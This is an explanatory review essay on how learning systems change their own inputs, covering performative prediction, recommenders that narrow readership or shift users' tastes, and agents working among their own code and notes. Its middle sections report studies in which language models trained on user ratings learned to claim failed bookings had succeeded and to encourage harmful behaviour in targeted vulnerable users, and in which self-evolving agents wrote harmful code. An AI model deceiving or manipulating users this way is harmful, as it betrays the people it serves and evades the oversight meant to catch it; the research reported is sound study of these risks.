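A fixed map also implies that the model's effect on people stays equally strong. If a bank's share of the market grows from 5% to 50%, the same credit model will affect ten times as many borrowers, and the bank's earlier data will understate how strongly borrowers respond. Retraining may then stop converging, even if the bank hasn't changed the model, the loss or the way it retrains.

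## Learning systems that gain by changing their own inputs

A forecaster who retrains on the coin's latest flips changes the coin only as a side effect, because each new model is chosen to best fit existing data, regardless of its effect on later flips. Other training methods do respond to that effect, sometimes without the developers' knowledge. The learner then changes its inputs because doing so raises its score.

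Krueger and colleagues describe this in terms of incentives. An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would raise the learner's score. It is revealed to a learner if, given enough capacity and training, that learner would show the behaviour more often than chance. Otherwise it is hidden. The learner pursues the incentive if it actually shows the behaviour. For example, memorising the test answers would raise any model's score, so that incentive is present. Developers hide it by keeping the test set out of training.

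A news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks has an incentive to drive away readers whose clicks are hard to predict. Training that judges each recommendation only by the click that follows hides this incentive, but comparing whole recommenders after a period of use may reveal it, because those with more predictable readers score better. Even then, a recommender might not act on the incentive, for instance because it is too hard to learn which stories drive which readers away.

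It is therefore difficult to tell from behaviour alone whether an incentive is hidden. Krueger and colleagues built two "unit tests", environments so simple that a learner should pursue any incentive revealed to it. A learner passes if it behaves as though there were no incentive to change its inputs.

### Two unit tests

In the supervised test, the learner predicts two random numbers at every step and receives no inputs. Both numbers have a mean of 0, so 0 is the best prediction for each. The second number always has a variance of 1. The first has a variance of σ² when a hidden state is 1, and is 0 when the state is 0. The next state is 0 if the learner's prediction for the second number is above 0.5, and 1 otherwise.

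Suppose σ² is 1. A learner that always predicts 0 for both numbers has an average squared error of 1 on each, or 2 in total. A learner that predicts just over 0.5 for the second number has an error of about 1.25 on it and none on the first, or about 1.25 in total, so there is an incentive to exaggerate the second prediction. Ordinary gradient descent doesn't find this strategy, because it adjusts the predictions to reduce the current step's error, and the exaggerated prediction only increases that error.

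The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous action.

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting adds 0.5 to the current reward and subtracts 1 from the next, so an agent that always cooperates earns 0 per step and one that always defects earns −0.5. But the researchers train the agent to be myopic, so that only the current reward counts. The intended behaviour is therefore to defect, and an agent passes by doing so even though it earns less. Developers might rely on myopia to prevent unwanted shifts, because a truly myopic learner gains nothing by improving its future inputs.

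With ordinary training, learners passed both tests almost every time. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel. After each interval, it replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth and makes random changes to settings such as the learning rate. With large populations, learners often failed both tests, although the environment and the score had not changed. Failures were more common with short intervals, which allow more rounds of selection. A large population is also more likely to contain a learner that happens to make its own future easier, and selection then copies it.

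Selection over many steps can favour learners that invest in the future. More surprisingly, agents also learned to cooperate when the selection interval was a single step. Krueger and colleagues explain this with an example in which five agents cooperate until one switches to defecting. Their example covers the first two steps, and the table continues it under the same rules. Each cell gives the agent's action and reward.

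| Step | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agents 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects, 0.5 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperate, 0 |
| 2 | Defects, −0.5 | Defects, 0.5 | Cooperate, 0 |
| 3 | Defects, −0.5 | Defects, −0.5 | Cooperate, 0 |
| 4 | Cooperates, −1 | Defects, −0.5 | Cooperate, 0 |
| 5 | Cooperates, 0 | Defects, −0.5 | Cooperate, 0 |
| 6 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperates, −1 | Cooperate, 0 |
| 7 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperate, 0 |

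Agent 1 gets more reward at first by defecting, so agent 2 becomes a copy of it. By step 3, both get less reward because of their own earlier defections, and selection replaces them with cooperators. Selection is based only on one step's reward, but that reward depends on what the agent did before, and an agent that cooperates now has usually cooperated before.

Two further experiments separate these explanations. The first replaced population-based training with an outer method that maximised the sum of rewards over the interval. Agents cooperated when the interval was longer than one step, but not otherwise, so optimising over several steps is enough to produce cooperation. The second used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from the rewards that have followed it, with no outer method and no weight on future rewards. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent learned to cooperate most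 of the time. It usually repeated its last action, so its estimate for cooperating came mostly from steps after cooperation, when rewards are higher.

This happened only when the agent began in the cooperative state with an artificial memory of a bad result from defecting. Without this setup, it always learned to defect. The experiment therefore shows that setting an algorithm to ignore future rewards doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour, but it provides little evidence about how often such algorithms behave non-myopically.

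### A recommender that narrows its readership

The third experiment simulates a news service with ten types of reader and ten types of article. At each step a reader arrives, and the recommender chooses an article for the top position. The reader then clicks on an article according to their interests. More loyal types of reader arrive more often. After each visit, the reader type's loyalty changes in proportion to its interest in the top article, and its interest in that type of article grows a little. The recommender therefore changes both which readers arrive (covariate shift) and what they click on (concept shift).

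The recommender was a small neural network that learned to predict clicks. Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with 20 recommenders each, with and without population-based training, which selected the most accurate recommenders every 10 steps. The readership typically shrank to a single type of reader within a few hundred steps. With population-based training, accuracy rose faster, the mix of readers and their interests changed faster, and their interests also changed more overall.

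A more accurate recommender might change its readers more however it was trained, so the researchers also compared the two methods at equal accuracy. Below 60% accuracy, population-based training caused less shift than ordinary training, and above 60% it caused more. They conclude that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive. The overall pattern held across various settings, as long as reader types were about equally common at first and the readership changed faster than readers' interests did.

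Krueger and colleagues built the incentive into the experiment by writing the rules for how a recommendation changes a reader, and they agree that some shift therefore occurs "by construction". They say the experiment tests whether a new training method can increase the shift by revealing the incentive. The comparison between methods is fair because both faced the same rules. But the experiment doesn't show how strong the effect would be in a real news service, since the researchers also chose how quickly readers' loyalty and interests respond.

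### Context swapping

To hide the incentive again, Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping. They run N learners in N copies of the environment and move every learner to the next copy after each step, so learner *i* is in copy (*i* + *t*) mod N at time *t*. With ten learners, learner 3 starts in copy 3, moves to copy 4, and reaches copy 0 after seven steps. If N is larger than the number of steps between rounds of selection, no learner returns to a copy before the next round.

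With swapping, an agent that cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma lowers its own reward, and the benefit goes to the next agent in that copy of the environment. Population-based training selects on relative scores, so helping a rival makes an agent less likely to survive. Swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to the level of ordinary training in both unit tests, and no Q-learning agent learned to cooperate most of the time. The main exception was a population of ten with selection after every step, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

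In the recommender experiment, swapping had no significant effect on the shift under population-based training, and without such training, swapping mainly made learning worse. The copies start with the same readers but soon diverge. A recommender that adapted to sports fans may move to a copy where most of the remaining readers follow politics, so it has to learn again. Swapping also assumes that the copies don't affect one another, which would be hard to arrange with real readers who share articles.

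### Better predictions and worse outcomes

A learner can reduce its mismatch by driving away the cases it handles badly. Suppose half of a news service's readers are sports fans and half follow politics, and a recommender predicts their clicks correctly at these invented rates.

| Readers | Current recommender | Best-fitted recommender | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sports fans | 88% | 90% | 2 points |
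| Politics readers | 50% | 80% | 30 points |
| Both groups together | 69% | 85% | 16 points |

If poor recommendations drive all the politics readers away, accuracy rises from 69% to 88% and mismatch falls from 16 points to 2, even though the recommender has learned nothing. Like Laland and Brown's animals, it has changed its surroundings in a way that improves its fit to them, but here the surroundings are people, and the politics readers have lost a service that could have suited them well.

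A learner can also gain from a shift while its mismatch grows. In the supervised unit test, predicting 0.5 for the second number lowers the total error from 2 to 1.25. But once the state is 0, predicting 0 would give a lower error on that step, so the learner has a mismatch of 0.25 that the honest learner doesn't have. The same thing happens with the performatively optimal forecast of the coin. A learner's score can therefore improve whether its mismatch rises or falls, and neither the score nor the mismatch measures whether the people involved are better off.

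### Changing what people want

A recommender may instead change the tastes of the users it already has. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) simulates users whose preferences move towards what they expect the system to offer. The simulation represents tastes as points on a circle, and all users start near 130°. It makes users choose less randomly in certain regions of the circle, where a recommender can get more engagement from them.

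The researchers compared a myopic recommender with one that used reinforcement learning to maximise long-run engagement. The reinforcement learning recommender drove users strongly towards one region, and the myopic one did so more weakly. They then measured how much users would value their choices according to three sets of preferences: those they had at the time, those they started with, and those they would have developed under random recommendations.

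| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Reinforcement learning with a penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Unpenalised reinforcement learning did best on the usual measure, engagement at the time, but what users ended up choosing had slightly negative value when judged by their initial preferences. The penalty, which rewarded the recommender for doing well on all three measures, reduced engagement by about 30% and greatly raised the other two scores.

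Like Krueger and colleagues, the researchers built the incentive into the simulation. They acknowledge that they chose a setup where reinforcement learning would act on that incentive, and say that not all real settings will be like this. In 2022, they wrote that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice.

Penalising such shifts before deployment requires forecasting how users will change. The researchers trained a model of users on 7,500 simulated histories of interactions with other recommenders. Its estimates ranked the recommenders correctly but were too high for unpenalised reinforcement learning. A recommender trained inside this model without a penalty had an estimated total of 7.17 on the three measures, but its true total was 3.36. For a penalised recommender, the estimate was 15.15 and the true total was 15.52. Perhaps the unpenalised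 recommender led users to tastes that were rare in the histories, so the user model was itself subject to distribution shift.

Penalties of this kind also depend on a user's initial preferences, or those under random recommendations, being a good standard. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) question this in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, using a formal model in which a system's actions can change the reward function by which a person judges it. In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob at first values seeing them at −100, but seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values them at 100 each time. If the system maximises the sum of Bob's ratings as he gives them, influencing him becomes the better choice from the third step, when the total reaches 100.

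They prove a more general version for cases with two possible reward functions and an irreversible switch. If the person's average long-run reward after the switch is higher than the best average without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always make the switch. Planning less far ahead removes this incentive, but the system may still influence people in other ways. Clickbait increases engagement immediately but reduces users' trust in the service later, so a system that considers only the next click will show it, while one that plans further ahead will avoid it.

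The apparent disagreement with Krueger and colleagues, who say that myopic learners have no incentive to cause shift, is partly about what counts as an incentive. A myopic recommender shows clickbait to get the click, and gains nothing from the loss of trust that follows. Carroll and colleagues count this as an incentive for influence because every optimal policy changes the user, compared with a system that does nothing. Even when myopia keeps a learner from profiting by later changes in people, the learner can still cause them.

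Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which preferences a system should serve. A system that serves people's final preferences is free to change those people. One that serves their initial preferences can lock those preferences in. In the paper's example, if Bob started as a conspiracy theorist, the system would keep him one. A rule that requires all of a person's possible selves to approve of the system, compared with having no system, avoids both problems, but in Bob's case it allows the system only to do nothing. All eight either allowed unwanted influence or were too cautious.

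*Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026), mentioned earlier, presents a framework that combines self-induced and exogenous shift. The framework addresses whether a learner can keep up with a changing environment, which is a separate problem from whether the learner changes people in ways they would accept.

### Language models trained on users' ratings

Training language models on user ratings gives them a similar incentive. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, on positive and negative ratings from simulated users. Before these rounds, the model had already received safety training and behaved well except in some cases where users asked for advice. Harmful behaviour still appeared within a few rounds.

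Much of the model's learned behaviour exploited weaknesses that users already had. The model learned to claim that failed flight bookings had succeeded, because users couldn't see the error and gave bad ratings when they heard about it. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage drug use or violence in users who wanted approval. Such behaviour raises ratings without necessarily changing the model's later inputs, so it isn't always self-induced shift.

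The clearest case of self-induced shift involved simulated users who were undecided about doing something harmful, such as trying smoking. Users who did it had a good experience and might then rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned not to mention the harmful consequences, which greatly increased the share of users who went ahead. It gained by changing the users who would later rate it. Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic because trying something harmful doesn't reliably improve people's mood.

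A further experiment on the therapy conversations addresses the broader objection that most people don't reward harmful advice. Even when only 2% of users would reward it, the model learned to recognise them from cues about their background, such as signs of gullibility or dependence. It encouraged these users' harmful behaviour and treated other users normally. Real vulnerable users may be harder to recognise than the simulated ones. Average ratings or a small sample of conversations could easily miss the problem. Standard tests for toxicity and for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) often didn't show that the trained models were any worse than before.

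These results are from 2024 and concern a model far weaker than those in use now. Williams and colleagues expected stronger training methods to make manipulation more effective, especially methods that explore more varied behaviour. They tried mixing safety examples into the training, which improved the model's scores on safety tests but reduced the harmful behaviour only a little. They also used another language model to filter out problematic conversations before training. This worked somewhat better, but the trained model sometimes learned subtler manipulation instead. Any manipulation the filter misses can still earn good ratings.

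## Language-model agents working among their own products

A language-model agent changes its inputs more directly than a recommender does, because it reads what it has written. Such an agent is a language model that repeatedly issues a command, reads the result and decides what to do next. Every command and result joins its transcript, which it reads before each new step. The agent also leaves behind code and notes that it or other agents will use later, and some of its text becomes training data for later models.

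In software, agents already produce much of what they later work on. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that its Claude models wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. This covers only new code, so Claude's share of all Anthropic's code is probably lower. But if Anthropic's figure is roughly right, Claude now often edits code that Claude wrote.

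A fair test of how an agent's own products affect its performance has to compare working among them with working in other surroundings, while keeping the task and its length the same. Otherwise the agent may do worse among its own products only because the later steps are harder or there is more to read.

### Errors in the transcript

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) describes self-induced distribution shift in GPT-3 models that OpenAI researchers trained to summarise whole novels. The models could read only 2,048 tokens at once, so a program cut each book into passages. The model summarised each passage, then summarised the summaries until one was left. Each model had trained on summaries written by a different model, so its own summaries were unfamiliar inputs. Wu and colleagues, following Krueger and colleagues, called this auto-induced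 distributional shift, and thought it was worse later in a book and at higher levels of summary.

They did not measure the effect systematically. They noticed that more training on single passages usually led to better summaries one level up, but better passage summaries would help there even if they were no more familiar to the model. In early tests, the model did better when it could read its own summaries of the preceding passages, and worse when it got the original text instead, because the 2,048-token context window left too little room for it.

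Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, measured how errors in a transcript affect later steps. Their task needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a list that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn it gets one word and must add that word's number to a running total. All but the two smallest models were almost always right on the first turn. But even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had a less than 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. A model with 99% accuracy on every turn would not fall below 50% until turn 69.

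Accuracy on single turns also fell as the task went on. The cause could have been the transcript's growing length or the growing number of mistakes in it. The study separated these causes by replacing the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, of which a chosen share were wrong, and measuring accuracy at turn 100. Each turn was scored only on its latest addition, so a wrong starting total did not count against the model. The transcripts were equally long and the last addition was equally hard, so any difference in accuracy came from the errors.

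Even with no errors in the transcript, models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, which is an effect of length. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose, an effect called self-conditioning. Very large models such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a correct transcript, but errors still lowered their accuracy. A likely reason is that language models learn to continue a text in the most probable way, and a column of wrong sums probably continues with another wrong sum. Continuing the pattern is a good heuristic for most text and lets a model learn a task from examples in its prompt.

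Unlike the other models, Qwen3 models with "thinking" switched on, which reasoned before each answer, were as accurate at turn 100 after a completely wrong transcript as after a correct one. This result helps to establish mismatch in the other models, because it shows that a better-fitted rule exists for the same transcript and sum. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning trained the reasoning models to get answers right instead of continuing the text. The set-up also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, and the models did not refer back to their earlier answers.

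Other remedies worked less well. Telling ordinary models to reason step by step did not remove the effect. Telling them to check their earlier totals helped the Gemma 3 models at first, but the checks filled up the transcript and accuracy then collapsed sooner. Showing the model only its most recent turns helped a lot, but this suits only tasks where older turns no longer matter.

The experiment separates the effect of errors from those of difficulty and length, but the researchers planted the errors themselves. An agent's real mistakes may cluster on hard steps or look more plausible than planted ones. Sinha and colleagues also read notes on failed runs from three agent benchmarks with more realistic tasks. They judged that about 20% of the failures on GAIA, which poses questions for general assistants, resembled self-conditioning. The figures were 33% for WebShop, a simulated online shop,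 and 48% for ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text. They acknowledge that these judgements are subjective. An agent may repeat a useless search because it is imitating its earlier actions or because it can't find a better approach.

Self-conditioning may matter less than these results from 2025 suggest, because many agents now reason before they act. But a model can safely ignore its old answers in the running-total task, while an agent that has written half a program has to take that code into account.

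### Code that an agent has to extend

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on building programs in stages. The benchmark has 36 problems with 196 checkpoints in total. In one problem, the agent first writes a tool that searches Python files. At later checkpoints, it has to make the tool search other languages, match patterns in the code's structure, and repair what it finds. At each checkpoint, the agent gets a new specification and the code it wrote before. It doesn't see the earlier conversation, so mistakes can carry forward only through the code.

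No model solved any problem from beginning to end. The best model, GPT-5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of checkpoints. Averaged over the models, programs passed the tests of their main new functions at 64.6% of checkpoints at the start of a problem but only 35.5% at the end, while the cost of a checkpoint rose by a factor of 2.2.

Two other measures, verbosity and erosion, describe the code itself. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicated or needlessly wordy. Erosion is the share of a program's complexity that is in its most complicated functions, those with a cyclomatic complexity (the number of independent paths through a function) above 10. For this calculation, each function has a mass equal to its cyclomatic complexity times the square root of its length in lines.

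In an invented example, a program has one function of complexity 12 and 100 lines, and ten functions of complexity 3 and 25 lines each. The big function has a mass of 120 and the others have 15 each, so erosion is 120/270, or 44%. If the agent adds its next feature by expanding the big function to complexity 20 and 144 lines, that function's mass rises to 240 and erosion rises to 62%.

Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs and verbosity in 75.5%. For comparison, the researchers sampled 13,667 commits (saved changes) from 473 Python projects on GitHub. Erosion averaged 0.68 in the agents' code and 0.34 in the GitHub projects, and it rose over time in 53% of those projects. It rose about five times faster per checkpoint in the agents' code than per commit in the projects, but this comparison is unfair to the agents because a checkpoint adds a whole feature, while a commit may change only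 a few lines.

These results don't isolate the effect of working on one's own code, because later checkpoints may be harder and the programs are longer by then. A control group of agents would have to start each checkpoint from clean code with the same functions. Orlanski and colleagues deliberately left such code out because it would break the link between an agent's early decisions and their consequences. That makes sense for testing whether agents can handle those consequences, but it leaves unknown how much of the decline the early decisions caused.

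In a related experiment, they gave three models a prompt that listed kinds of needless code to avoid. The first two columns of figures show average erosion, and the last two show the share of checkpoints at which the program passed every test.

| Model | Erosion, plain prompt | Erosion, tidy-code prompt | Solved, plain prompt | Solved, tidy-code prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0.64 | 0.42 | 11.2% | 11.2% |
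| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 10.7% | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 14.8% | 9.2% |

The code became much tidier, but the agents solved no more checkpoints. If untidy code were the main cause of later failures, tidier code should have helped. The prompt may also have distracted the agents, hiding a benefit. Either way, the benchmark shows that agents' code gets worse by these two measures, but not that this is why they fail.

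Even a perfect control would not show mismatch, because tangled code is harder for everybody. Researchers would also have to train or instruct an agent for tangled code and test whether it did better on such code.

### Notes written before the work

Agents also write instructions for themselves. Many software projects contain a context file, often called AGENTS.md, which tells coding agents how the project is organised and which tools to use. Several coding agents have a command that writes this file. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested whether the files help. They used 300 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, and 138 new tasks from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had committed context files.

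Four agents, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.1 mini and Qwen3-30B-Coder, attempted each task once under each condition. With a file that the agent had written, the success rate averaged 0.5 points lower on SWE-bench and 2 points lower on the new tasks than with no file. Both differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.87 and 0.37). With files that developers had committed, the success rate was 2.4 points higher than with no file, which could also be due to chance (p = 0.21). Agents succeeded more often with the developers' files than with the agent-written ones (p = 0.038), but this was one of four comparisons, so the evidence is weak.

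The agents' own files made tasks 20% to 23% more expensive. Agents followed the instructions in the files. For example, they used the tool uv 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, but didn't solve more tasks. The project overviews didn't help them find the relevant files sooner either.

Because the tasks were the same in every condition, the study isolates the effect of adding a file. It gives little reason to think that a file is useless because the agent using it also wrote it. When the two weaker models used files written by GPT-5.2 or Sonnet 4.5 instead of their own, they did 2% better on SWE-bench and 3% worse on the new tasks. The effect on time and tokens may also depend on the set-up. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) cites a study of OpenAI's Codex agents in which context files saved both,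 though that study did not control for how the agents received the files.

Skills are longer sets of instructions for a class of tasks, sometimes with scripts and examples. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 87 tasks in eight fields, from cybersecurity to finance. In the main experiment, skills that people had selected raised the average pass rate of 18 combinations of model and software from 33.9% to 50.5%. In a further condition, tested with three combinations, the agent first wrote its own skills for the task and then had only those skills to work with. The table gives pass rates, and those for self-written skills are calculated from the differences that Li and colleagues report.

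| Agent | No skills | Self-written skills | Curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

The tasks were again the same, so writing skills first did make these agents worse, but the comparison doesn't separate the possible causes. Li and colleagues examined the runs and found that some agents never discovered the skills they had written, some put effort into writing skills instead of solving the tasks, and some followed instructions that were wrong but confidently worded. Only the wrong instructions are clearly a case of an agent being misled by something it had added to its own environment.

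The size of the effect has also changed. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, gives −1.3 points for self-written skills on an earlier version of the benchmark, while the later figures are −8.1 to −11.5 points. The gap suggests the effect depends a good deal on the models, the tasks or how the skills are written.

Good skills can also fail to help. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026), agents given the same curated skills performed substantially worse when they had to choose which skills to load, whether or not irrelevant ones were mixed in. So a low score with self-written skills is poor evidence of how well the agent wrote them.

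### Notes and tools that helped

Other experiments have found large benefits from self-made notes. In *Dynamic Cheatsheet*, Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) let a model save useful methods as it worked through a series of problems. In the Game of 24, where the player must combine four numbers to make 24, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 10% to 99% after it found a short Python program that solved the puzzles, saved it and reused it. The puzzles were the same with and without the memory, so the gain came from the notes. However, a person could have given the model the same hint, so the gain doesn't depend on the notes being self-made.

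*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) is an agent that plays the computer game Minecraft. It uses GPT-4 to write small programs for tasks such as mining or fighting, and saves the ones that work in a library to reuse. When the researchers removed the library, the agent's progress levelled off. It discovered 73% fewer kinds of item when GPT-4 no longer checked whether tasks had succeeded. A library of untested programs would presumably have been much less useful.

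These agents saved methods after trying them. In SkillsBench and the study of context files, agents wrote instructions before starting the work, when they could add little to what they already knew or could read in the project. This timing may explain much of the difference in results, but none of these experiments varied it while keeping everything else the same. The Game of 24 also suits reuse unusually well because one program solves every puzzle, whereas a method saved from one software project may not work in the next.

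### Agents that learn from their own records

A note can make an agent better at one thing and worse at another. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, studied self-evolving agents, which update their memory, tools or model from experience. The paper measured the agents' safety rather than their success at the original tasks.

In one experiment, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B went through three rounds of SWE-bench problems and wrote down strategies based on its attempts. The researchers then asked it to write harmful code. It refused 99.4% of the requests without the strategies and 54.4% with them. The share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

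The requests and the model were the same, so the notes caused the change. The experiment doesn't show that it mattered who wrote them. A page of coding strategies by a human expert might also lead the model to treat every request as a programming problem. A condition with human-written notes of the same length would settle this.

In another experiment, Shao and colleagues gave seven leading models records of past cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. A service agent's records might show, for example, that customers who got refunds gave good ratings. The agent might then offer refunds to people who had not asked for one. In more than 60% of cases, models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose actions that had earned good ratings before, even though those actions went against the interests of the user or the business. The team wrote these records by hand for better control.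 They also let an agent build up its own records over 100 rounds of simulated conversation, and reported similar results in this more realistic set-up.

They report that agents created and reused tools with possible security flaws in over 76% of cases. The agents also failed to reject malicious tools from the internet nearly 93% of the time.

The last kind of self-evolution changes the model itself. In Absolute Zero, a model invents coding problems, tries to solve them and trains on the results. Shao and colleagues tested models based on Qwen2.5, with 7 or 14 billion parameters, before and after this training, and all of them became less safe. They also repeated the training with two 7-billion-parameter models, testing them every 10 steps, and safety drifted downwards over 200 steps. Further training on harmless tasks written by people can also weaken a model's refusals, so the study again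 lacks a comparison with the same amount of training on problems the model didn't invent.

### Text from earlier models

Developers often train new models on text from the internet, which now includes a great deal of text by earlier models. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) studied models that each learn from the previous model's output. In the process they call model collapse, later models lose rare cases first and eventually produce poor, repetitive text.

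For example, suppose a model estimates the average and variance of people's heights from 100 measurements, generates 100 new heights from them, and passes these to the next model, which does the same. With the standard estimate, each generation loses 1% of the variance on average, because a sample rarely includes the extremes. After 100 generations, about 37% is left, and very tall and very short people have almost disappeared from the generated data, though the real population hasn't changed. The last model doesn't fit that population because it learned from the previous model's output rather than from measurements of people.

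Model collapse happens when generated data replace the real data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) argued in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that data usually accumulate instead. They proved for a simplified regression problem that the error grows in proportion to the number of generations if each new batch replaces the last. If each batch is added to the existing data, the error never exceeds about 1.64 times its original level, because each new batch is a smaller share of the total (the tenth is only a tenth). They found the same contrast in experiments with small language models.

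Accumulation prevents runaway collapse, but the generated data may still do harm. In *Strong Model Collapse* (2025), Dohmatob and colleagues proved, also for regression, that if even 1% of the training data is synthetic, adding more of the same mixture can stop improving the model. The two results are compatible, since an error can stay within a limit and still be larger than with real data alone. Both proofs assume unfiltered data, but developers filter what they collect.

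Experiments on model collapse isolate the effect of self-generated data, because researchers can train one model on real text and another on the same amount of generated text. The results are less informative about models now in use, because their developers mix, select and check their data, and few publish how.

### Niche construction as measurement and as analogy

The position paper *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) criticizes the assumption that the environment is independent of the agent, and calls AI design based on it "solipsistic". It argues that once people, institutions and other AI systems respond to an agent, the probabilities of moving between states depend on the agent's policy, as in performative reinforcement learning. It also argues that an agent that aggressively exploits past patterns undermines itself, because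 it gives others more reason to adapt and so end those patterns.

It is well established that deployed systems can change their own conditions, but the claim about self-undermining is an argument supported by reasoning and examples. The opening example, in which rival reservation systems leave fully booked restaurants empty, is an imagined evening in 2027. Another example is research in which pricing algorithms learned to charge more than competitive prices without communicating. The algorithms did shape one another's conditions, but sellers want high prices, and the buyers bore the loss. The example therefore shows a self-induced shift that harms other people, with no sign of mismatch in the algorithms.

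Their description of AI research is fair for models that learn from a fixed collection of text, but it has many exceptions. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (Zong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) surveys dozens of methods in which an agent's opponents, tasks or rewards change as it learns. Some turn the agent's failures into new practice problems. Developers arrange these changes to keep the agent learning, whereas an agent in use may cause changes that nobody planned. The survey classifies the methods but does not measure whether such training prepares agents for the effects of their own deployment.

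Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence*, use niche construction to describe recent developments such as systems of cooperating agents, which they call a biological analogy. Their formulas define an AI system's "institutional fitness" as a weighted sum of its capability, the trust it earns, its affordability and its compliance with local rules. They leave the full estimation of these quantities to future work, so the formulas organise the analogy but do not test whether agents change the conditions that determine which agents survive.

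To be a niche constructor in the biologists' sense, a coding agent would have to change the code, and the changed code would have to affect which agents developers keep or how they train the next ones. Orlanski and colleagues measured the first step. Researchers could test the second by having several agents extend programs written by one of them, by the others and by people, and checking whether the agents' ranking changes. An agent that ranked higher on its own programs would have changed its surroundings in its own favour, though its changes could instead favour its rivals and lower its rank.

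## Does more influence bring more mismatch?

A coding agent that fixes one bug leaves its surroundings almost unchanged. An agent that writes most of a company's software shapes the code it will work on next year, and probably also the way the company tests and documents that code. One might therefore expect agents with more influence to undermine the rules they rely on. The argument has four premises:

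1. The agent relies on rules fitted to earlier conditions.
2. The more influence it has, the more it changes its environment.
3. Those changes disturb the regularities its rules rely on.
4. It adapts more slowly than it changes things.

If all four hold, mismatch grows with influence, where influence means how much an agent's choice of behaviour can change the environment it later meets. Influential agents can still do well despite the greater mismatch. A large firm may lose more than a small one through outdated habits and still make far more money, because its influence earns it more than the habits cost.

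### Measuring influence

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a measure of a firm's influence over the people who use its service. For each action *f* that the firm could take, such as deploying a different model, they compare a person's present data, z(*u*), with the data that the same person would produce under *f*, written z_f(*u*). They average the distance between the two over all people, and take the largest average that any available action would produce:

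P = max over *f* of the average over *u* of E[dist(z(*u*), z_f(*u*))].

Suppose a video service has two alternatives to its current recommendations. One would change the watching time of a tenth of its viewers by two hours a week and leave the rest unchanged, for an average change of 0.2 hours. The other would change every viewer's watching time by half an hour a week. The service's performative power over watching time is the larger of the two averages, 0.5 hours a week.

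P is the largest effect the firm could have, but a powerful firm could leave everything alone, or use its power to prevent change, as a thermostat keeps a room's temperature steady. So the premise that more influence brings larger changes isn't true by definition. It is a claim about how agents behave, and it is plausible because people mostly seek influence in order to use it.

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured performative power in online search. They gave 85 volunteers a browser extension that rearranged some search results at random before the page appeared. This delayed the page by about 40 milliseconds, too little to notice. Over five months they collected 45,625 usable clicks, nearly 99% of them on Google.

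When Google's top result stayed in place, volunteers clicked on it 43% of the time. Moving it down one place cut this to 24%, and moving it down two places cut it to about 16%. The researchers recruited the volunteers personally, so the exact figures may not hold for everyone, although the European Commission had found a similar effect of a two-place move in Britain. These figures are a lower limit on a search engine's power, because it could do much more than swap two results.

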